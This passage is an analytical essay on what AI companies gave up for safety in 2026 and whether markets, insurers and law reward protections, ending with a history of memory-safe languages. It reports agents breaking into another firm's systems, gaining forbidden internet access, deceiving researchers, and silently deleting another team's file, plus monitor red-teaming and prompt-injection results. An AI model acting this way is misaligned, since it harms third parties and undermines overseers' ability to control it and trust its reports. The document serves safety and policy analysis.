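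OpenAI already had a protection that could have stopped this. It was monitoring agents' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model, Yang Chen reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. One OpenAI team had also noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what those signs meant.

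OpenAI could afford monitoring and was already paying for it elsewhere, so the missing monitor is poor evidence that the company found monitoring too expensive. OpenAI had misjudged which work was dangerous enough to need monitoring, and a larger safety budget would have helped only if the company had spent some of it on these tests.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it restarted

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures.

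On August 7 OpenAI reported a second reason to slow down. Early tests of Astra, its next model, couldn't rule out hacking abilities at the Critical level. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model's development because of its hacking abilities.

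On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads would also stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Yang reports that OpenAI reassigned many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring, and that its leaders gave no estimate of the total delay. Monitoring now used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

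In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, its second pause, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. OpenAI then stopped giving its frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). This change adds work that continues after the pause, because an agent that will later browse the live web presumably has to practise on stored or simulated pages, which somebody must prepare.

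During the second pause, OpenAI also confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, the ability that customers for agents want most.

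| What OpenAI gave up | Last reported status |
|---|---|
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Ended by August 18 |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 |
| Research workloads awaiting safer systems | Some slowly resuming on August 26 |
| Eleven days of training on its most capable models | Ended on October 1 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
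| Internet access while training frontier models | Withdrawn in October |

The largest run may be the most expensive item in the table. Wallstreetcn's October 2026 report describes a restart of reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models in general, but it doesn't mention that run, so the restart isn't evidence that the run went ahead.

OpenAI's customers noticed the slowdown much less than its researchers did. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September, about a month after saying the model might have Critical hacking abilities, and launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waiting for an improved Astra got one about a month later than planned. OpenAI gave up the sales it would have made from GPT-6.1 in the meantime, but it still had a new and very capable model to sell.

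### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic made its first large sacrifice of 2026 in April, before any of these incidents, when it released its new model, Mythos Preview, only to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity companies. It feared that others might misuse the model's hacking skills. Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to limit a new model in this way. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the group, at least for a time. It lost less ground to OpenAI than it might have, because OpenAI also planned to offer its new cybersecurity product to only a few partners.

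Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the same month. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, also took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security standards before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic would have paid these people anyway, so it mainly gave up the features and research they would have produced.

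Anthropic was slower to accept that it should pause training, arguing that it had no immediate need to as long as it followed its own safeguards. But at the start of September, it disclosed that it had stopped some work after the July incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It had paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside parties, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

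In October Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its evaluators can no longer see directly how an agent behaves on the open web, where many customers will use it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the largest voluntary measures on November 30 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model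 that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It has paused some model launches too.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the same delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

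Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right because they measure different things. Amodei compares the delay with the gap between rival companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, starting the next model six weeks late would use up nearly half of its lead. The AI Futures Project asks how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive, and most of the work that leads to them can continue during the delay. Researchers can still improve their methods, run smaller experiments and use existing models to write code. When pretraining begins in January, it should benefit from what they have learned since November.

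A simple formula connects the two figures:

delay in capabilities = length of the pause × share of progress lost during it

A delay of two to three days is equivalent to losing about 5–7% of the progress Anthropic would otherwise have made over the six weeks. If all research had stopped, the delay would have been the full six weeks. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, but a modest correction wouldn't bring the delay up to six weeks.

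The share also depends on what Anthropic does with the computing power it would have used for pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend the pause on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, though another reader replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

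The AI Futures Project expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, even though it seems shorter, if Anthropic applies it to every new model while AI is speeding up its own development. Each model would then start helping to build the next one two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60–90 days, and Lifland gives median estimates for both waits.

| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
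|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. They also show that a measure's commercial cost is a poor guide to how much it slows dangerous capabilities. The 14-day wait delays dangerous capabilities for longer than the pretraining delay does, even though Anthropic could sell a new model to customers throughout the wait. The pretraining delay leaves the company without its next product for six more weeks.

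These figures don't measure how much safer the pretraining delay will make the next model. Anthropic's security staff get six weeks to protect the model's weights, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. The delay is valuable if they finish work they would otherwise have done after training began, or not at all.

### How far the companies would go

Amodei is willing to slow down but opposes a pause in AI development. In the same essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

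RogerDearnaley, one of StanislavKrym's readers, offers a calculation that could lead a worried company to this position. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would give up the better odds without preventing the race. It would do better to ask for rules that slow everybody, and meanwhile slow down only as far as its lead allows. The conclusion depends on the 20-point difference between Anthropic and its rivals. Every company has a reason to believe it is the safest, and if several believe this, they can all justify continuing.

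Lifland disagrees with the premise that a few careful companies can make the risk very small in a year or two. He thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. Six weeks is a tiny sacrifice compared with that proposal, and is closer to the two to nine months of extra time for safety that Greenblatt expected from a leading company acting without government help.

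Much less is public about what other companies have given up. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a pause in training, so Google, Meta, xAI and the main Chinese companies had announced none by early September. They may have slowed down privately, as Anthropic did for several weeks. Google and Meta had similar reasons to do so, since Meta confirmed in August and Google in September that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

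Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with more than 1,100 signatures. It asked the US government to help build a way to slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours. The two companies gave up little by endorsing it, because the mechanism it asks for would also slow their rivals.

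Chinese companies affect the American ones mainly by limiting how long they think they can wait. Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are 6–12 months behind at most, with few exceptions. A six-week delay is well within that lead, but a pause of several years would exceed it.

### Why the companies acted when they did

Danger best explains why the slowdown began in the summer. Anthropic had seen no need to pause until its own models took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI halted work as soon as it understood what its agents had done. OpenAI then slowed Astra because of test results, without waiting for an accident. According to Yang, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said no single event had led to the decision. Researchers had seen abilities grow faster than they expected and had also seen varying degrees of misalignment.

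In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI didn't pause until agents had broken into another firm, even though its staff had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in May. A company that increases safety spending only after an accident will spend too little before the first one. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview are the main evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue because of a danger it has only predicted.

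Rivalry probably helped keep the pauses short, though it didn't prevent them. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work during the same summer, which reduced what either could lose to the other. RogerDearnaley estimates that safety problems in the autumn set OpenAI back about as much as the six-week delay set Anthropic back. If so, Anthropic's later decision may have left the two companies in roughly the same positions relative to each other as before. But they hadn't arranged this, and neither could count on the other to slow down next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

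Companies also benefit from being seen to slow down, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. He also thinks Anthropic only sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage for safety, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

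Fear of a worse reputation is a more plausible reason for the pauses than the desire for publicity that some critics see. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's first disclosure of the Hugging Face hack "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That may be fair to the announcement, but Anthropic kept its summer pause private for weeks, and OpenAI could have praised its own caution without cancelling a model. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and an agent that deceived paying customers could have damaged those plans more than a month's delay. If so, protecting the public also serves the company's financial interest, at least for failures that customers would notice.

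The prospect of new laws explains more about the November measures, which followed no accident. Amodei presents them as first steps towards legislation he wants Congress to pass. The 14-day wait is a shorter trial of the 60–90 day wait he proposes for everyone. He announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading and a few weeks before a new Congress was due to take office, as calls for AI restrictions were growing. OpenAI had taken a similar position in September, when it promised to work with other companies on common standards "with or without government support".

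A company that expects new rules benefits from testing them early because it can influence their design and will have less to change when they arrive. It also has a reason to prefer rules it already follows. If such benefits were Anthropic's main motive, then if Congress doesn't act, the waiting period will probably stay at 14 days or disappear. A company worried mainly about danger would lengthen the wait as its models improved, even if its rivals had no waiting period.

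## Whether customers, insurers and law reward protection

An AI company that cancels a deceptive model expects customers to notice the deception, and they probably would. But few customers can tell whether an agent's sandbox is secure or its monitor works, so they may refuse to pay extra for either.

### The market for lemons

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, uses the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to explain why insecure products sell. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers realise this. Anderson argued that the same thing happens in markets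 for security products.

The same could happen with agents. In a hypothetical example, buyers would pay $40 a month for an agent with good protections and $25 for one without. The protected agent costs $30 to supply and the other costs $20. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer a price that reflects the average agent on the market.

| Share of agents with protection | Price | Profit on a protected agent | Profit on an unprotected agent |
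|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 50% | $32.50 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 33% | $30.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 0% | $25.00 | –$5.00 | $5.00 |

The protections are worth $15 to the buyer and cost the seller $10, so both would gain if the buyer could check them. Because the buyer can't, each seller earns $10 more per customer by leaving them out, whatever its rivals do. The buyers suffer the accidents and would pay to prevent them, so this failure doesn't depend on harm to outsiders.

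The problem is worse for agents than for used cars because an agent's maker can weaken its protections in any update, while the seller of a used car can't easily make the car worse after the sale.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ignorant as buyers, and calls the result a market for "silver bullets". It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in fits this view, since the company had misjudged its own risk. A duty to disclose would help if sellers are hiding what they know, but if they don't know either, somebody has to test the products first.

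### What buyers can find out

Makers of agents publish little that would help a buyer judge their safety. In the AI Agent Index, which covers public information up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Only three had documented testing by an outside party, and nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine. A year earlier, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also reported in *The AI Agent Index* that there was plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

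The gaps in safety information are largest in products for businesses. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, and 66% of the entries for business agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, names the firm that tested its product by trying to break into it, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

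An empty entry doesn't prove that an agent lacks protection, because some makers may protect their agents without saying so. But a maker with good results has a reason to publish them if customers care, so an empty entry suggests that the results are poor or that few customers ask.

Independent tests could fill some of the gaps. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

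| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely conclude that the models at the bottom cheat far more than those at the top. Smaller differences are less reliable, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly up to Gemini 4 Neon's score. The company name is a poor guide to a model's score, since Google and Anthropic each have models with very different scores. A buyer also can't tell from one test which model is safest. Faisal reports, for example, that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

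The tracker also compares models rather than the whole products customers buy. Two builders may use the same model, one in a strict sandbox and the other with full access to the user's computer, and the model's cheating score will be the same for both. How a test was run also matters. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, describes the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. OpenAI thinks an evaluation report should explain how the testers checked for refusals, which can hide the behaviour being tested.

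The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection, which Anthropic commissioned, compared products with their protections on and off. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time when nothing checked the agent's actions. In this test, choosing a more resistant model reduced successful attacks more than switching on a reviewer did. The results may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

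### Whether test results affect sales

The tracker is only days old, so sales figures can't yet reflect it. Anthropic evidently thinks safety results help to sell agents, because it included the comparison with OpenAI when it announced its new default. The customers in that announcement mostly give other reasons for using the monitor. Adobe's engineers, for example, receive finished web pages to review. The payroll company Gusto comes closest to choosing the monitor for safety. It adopted the monitor because permission prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip the checks altogether, though it could have kept the prompts if it had wanted only safety.

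Clearer evidence would come from a model that gets a bad score while its price and abilities stay the same. If Gemini 3.8 Flash lost business customers over the next few months and similar models with better scores didn't, the tracker would be a likely cause. But customers might also leave because cheating produces bad work, which they would notice without the tracker. A loss of customers after a bad prompt-injection score would be stronger evidence that the score mattered, since most customers never see an attack.

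Charging only for completed tasks rewards finished work more directly than safety. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some large customers now pay only when the AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. A guarantee like this is a classic remedy for a market in lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad, because a seller of bad products can't afford to offer it. However, it covers only the quality that the contract measures, so an agent that frees up storage by deleting another team's file would still count as having completed its task.

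Contracts that pay per completed task could even discourage protections. At the completion rate reported in the CaMeL paper, a seller with such a contract would lose about 8% of its revenue by adopting that design, and would also pay for the extra tokens. A contractual penalty for damage would correct this, provided the customer can detect the damage.

### Who pays for monitoring

So far, AI companies have mostly absorbed the cost of monitoring. OpenAI told The Register in August that it wouldn't pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web. That promise concerned internal research, so it doesn't settle who will pay for the customer-agent monitoring that began in September.

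In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for Claude Code's monitor and planned to do the same within about a month for large companies and customers who pay by the token. This is a real price cut for customers who pay by the token. For subscribers, the charge was never a good measure of what they would pay, because subscriptions already cover only part of what heavy users cost. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) describes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which ran agents on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until they reached the weekly limits. A few extra tokens per action matter little to a company that may lose thousands of dollars on a heavy user.

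These decisions suggest that both companies consider monitoring worth paying for, and that Anthropic expected even a small charge to put some users off. They don't show that customers place no value on monitoring, since people who chose the monitor before August paid for its tokens, though some of them were probably paying for fewer interruptions. Anthropic could learn how much customers value the monitoring itself by offering the monitor to randomly chosen customers at different prices, alongside a mode that interrupts just as rarely but checks nothing.

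A company that can't charge for a protection has to cover its cost some other way, such as by raising the price of every plan, lowering usage limits or accepting a smaller profit. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, and investors may be less patient about such costs once it goes public. A protection that brings in no revenue of its own is easy to cut when a company has to save money.

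### Making somebody liable

Liability can make a protection worthwhile even if no customer asks for it. Anderson gives the example of fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. A rule that makes the right party pay for accidents may therefore improve safety without increasing the safety budget.

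In the earlier example, a protection costs 33 cents per task and saves the developer 25 cents and outsiders 75 cents. The developer will adopt the protection if it expects to pay for at least eight cents of the outsiders' losses, or about 11%. If only one victim in ten gets compensation, the expected payment is 7.5 cents, and the protection still costs the developer slightly more than it saves. Victims' ability to discover and prove what an agent did may therefore matter as much as the wording of the law.

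Deciding who should pay for harm is difficult because several parties shape what an agent does. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company selling tools for building agents can't foresee every use, and the business using those tools can't inspect the model. Courts may first hold liable whoever dealt with the victim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An airline can recover such compensation from its software supplier only if their contract allows it, and suppliers usually limit their liability.

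Another approach is to put the cost of attacks on whoever can protect the most people at once. Anderson describes a proposal by the economist Hal Varian to charge network operators for attacks that start on their networks, so that they would supply their users with protective software. AI companies can similarly protect many people at once, since most builders use one of a few families of models and keep many of the default settings.

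The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make software suppliers more liable. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the maker was negligent. The directive covers lost data only if the owner didn't use it for professional purposes, so it could help someone whose agent erased family photographs but not a firm whose agent erased customer records. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude some popular agents.

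### Insurers and large buyers

An insurer can reward protection by charging a lower premium. Suppose a builder pays $50,000 a year for liability insurance and the insurer offers a 20% discount for using a sandbox and a monitor. The builder would save $10,000 a year and will adopt them if they cost less than that. The insurer can also inspect the sandbox, which few customers can do, so it can partly overcome the lemons problem.

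Some insurers are avoiding the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies, which applies to any use of AI.

An insurance exclusion makes a builder bear its own losses, which should make it more careful about accidents it could afford. It has much less effect on accidents that would bankrupt the builder, because a firm with $5 million can't lose more than that, whether the damage is $6 million or $600 million. The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the agent. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance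 for those that pass. Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, but builders may replace an agent's model every few months, so a discount for a particular protection will involve a lot of guesswork.

Large buyers can demand evidence before they sign a contract. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as the SOC 2 audit of how a company handles data. Business customers often require these certificates, which probably explains why they are much more common than safety results. If the same customers required tests of the agent itself, many more sellers would probably run them.

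Governments are among the largest buyers. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and keep a person in charge. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has since announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of leading models but decided not to publish it. Private buyers therefore can't use its tests.

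### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its broadest safety duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties give AI companies a reason to pay for monitoring and secure test environments, but they don't cover whether a builder should use a sandbox.

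Builders have comparable duties only if their agent does "high-risk" work, such as screening job applicants. The agent must then resist attacks and errors, and a person must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses like recruitment. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, although it can delete a company's data.

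California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. AI companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI now monitors this kind of internal use heavily. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

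SB 53 covers few everyday accidents, because it defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### When rules buy paperwork

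SB 53 lets each company write its own safety plan and penalizes companies that break theirs. A company that has promised to monitor its agents can no longer quietly stop, which makes its safety budget harder to cut. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so vaguely that nobody can prove a violation. The AI Act's human oversight rules have a different weakness, because a builder might try to meet them with approval prompts that people click through.

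Certificates can mislead buyers too. Anderson describes the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, in which the seller chooses and pays the testing laboratory. Sellers looked for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. A certificate could also weaken liability. If a bank's customer challenged a forged digital signature, a court might be less willing to order the release of technical documents about a certified product.

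AI testing firms have similar customers. Gray Swan funds its own public tracker and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them documentation that "satisfies regulators and auditors". A developer could want that documentation without wanting to learn anything from the test.

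A test that the seller pays for can still be informative if the seller can't prepare for it. Anthropic hired the testing firm Apollo Research to attack Claude Code's monitor, strengthened the monitor against the attacks that worked, then had Apollo try a second set that Anthropic had never seen. On that second set, the strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks that the original version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Customers can learn more about the monitor from these results than from a certificate, though Anthropic decided whether to publish them.

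Under the Orange Book, its earlier standard for secure computers, the US government avoided the conflict of interest by testing the products that it would have to rely on. A bank or hospital group choosing an agent could do the same, using its own tasks and attacks that the seller hasn't seen. In the same trial, it could count the tasks that the protection blocked and decide whether the protection was worth losing them.

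## How memory-safe languages were adopted

Large buyers could reward good protections by testing agents before signing a contract, but agents are too new to show how developers respond to such pressure over decades. Programming languages have a longer record. Since the 1990s, programmers have had a growing choice of memory-safe languages, which rule out a common and dangerous kind of error but used to make programs slower. Developers of most business software accepted the loss of speed early on, but most developers of operating systems and browsers kept using unsafe languages for more than twenty years.

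### What a memory error is

Suppose a program stores a list of ten names in memory and somebody asks for the eleventh. A program written in a memory-safe language reports an error, but one written in C or C++ may return whatever is stored after the tenth name, which could be a password, unless the programmer has written a check. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses much the same example in guidance it wrote with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. An attacker who can also write data past the end of the list may be able to take over the program.

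Programs can also use memory at the wrong time. When a program finishes with some data, it frees the memory for other uses. If another part of the program still has the old address, it may later read or overwrite something unrelated. Programmers call this a use-after-free error. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes one in the Edge browser. Edge saved the address of some data, ran code from a web page, and then used the address, even though the page's code could have freed the data.

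In 2012, a flaw later known as Heartbleed was introduced into OpenSSL, a program many websites use to encrypt connections. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back. Because of one missing check on the message's length, the server returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory. According to University of Waterloo teaching slides, about 17% of the internet's secure web servers, or roughly half a million, were probably vulnerable when the flaw became public in April 2014. Thieves used it to take the social insurance numbers of 900 Canadian taxpayers.

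McCamant's *Memory Safety Introduction* explains that C and C++ leave such checks to the programmer for reasons of speed, simplicity and history. A large program uses memory in so many places that even experts make mistakes. In another Edge flaw, the programmer had written a correct check, but a later step changed the length of the text.

Memory errors long accounted for most of the serious flaws in large C and C++ programs. At Microsoft they made up about 70% of catalogued security flaws each year from 2006 to 2018, despite training, code review and automatic analysis. Chromium's *Memory safety* gives the same share for 912 serious bugs in Google's Chrome browser since 2015, and half of those memory errors were use-after-free errors. Some figures are less certain. Gaynor's *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering* cites a Google estimate of 90% for Android, but Google later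 counted 76% for 2019.

### The languages that spread despite being slower

Most programmers could avoid these errors long before Heartbleed. Python appeared in 1991, Java in the mid-1990s and C# in 2000. All three have a garbage collector, which automatically frees memory holding data that the program can no longer reach. They also check that a position in a list exists before the program uses it. By 2019, according to Microsoft, most languages in use were memory-safe because they had some form of garbage collection.

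Garbage collection uses extra memory and computing, and it can pause a program unpredictably. Developers probably accepted these drawbacks more because it saved them work than because it kept attackers out. A programmer who doesn't manage memory by hand has less code to write and fewer unexplained crashes to investigate. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) argues that a developer's core job is to build features, not to worry about security. Many of the company's teams had already chosen languages such as C# for new customer features.

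The evidence that productivity was the cause is mostly indirect. Java had other attractions, such as running on different kinds of computer without changes, and computers were getting faster every year. The slowdown also mattered little in many programs. CISA notes that garbage collection is less disruptive to programs whose speed depends on people, networks or disks rather than the processor. A payroll system spends much of its time waiting for people, networks and disks, just as an agent in a sandbox spends most of its time waiting for its model.

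### Why operating systems and browsers waited for Rust

An operating system must not pause unpredictably, because every other program depends on it. A browser on a cheap phone has little memory available. Developers of both therefore kept using C and C++, and tried to find memory errors or limit the damage they caused.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released the first stable version of Rust in 2015. Rust doesn't need a garbage collector because it does most of its memory checks before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner no longer needs it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects any code that might use the data after it has been freed. Code with the Edge error described above wouldn't compile. Rust still checks many list positions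 while the program runs, but Microsoft's *Why Rust for safe systems programming* (2019) describes its speed as comparable to that of C and C++.

Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in blocks of code marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. Reviewers can then concentrate on those blocks, whereas in C++ they have to examine the whole program.

The alternatives to memory-safe languages were becoming less practical for Chrome. Google (2021) looked for a way to add Rust-like checks to C++ but concluded that the language wasn't designed for them, so the remaining options were to make C++ safer but slower or to use another language. Chromium's developers were also reaching the limits of sandboxing, since each sandbox needs its own process (a separately running program), and phones can run only so many. Their security rules sometimes stopped them from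 releasing a feature because another process would have used too many resources. Rust made some sandboxes unnecessary. For example, when the developers rewrote a QR code generator in Rust, they no longer had to sandbox it, and it ran 20 times faster.

Three costs remained:

- Training: Microsoft (2019) cites a Facebook engineer who saw experienced C and C++ programmers become comfortable with Rust in about four weeks and fairly fluent in eight. At $60 an hour, eight weeks' pay comes to $19,200. This is an upper limit on the cost, because people who are learning still get some work done.
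- Rewriting: large companies have many millions of lines of C and C++ that already work.
- Connecting old code to new: Rust can't check what happens inside a C++ library, and the two languages represent data differently. Microsoft listed this among its worries in 2019, and Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for such work in 2024. Rust Foundation's *Rust/C++ Interop Initiative* (2026) was still reporting on unfinished work in September 2026.

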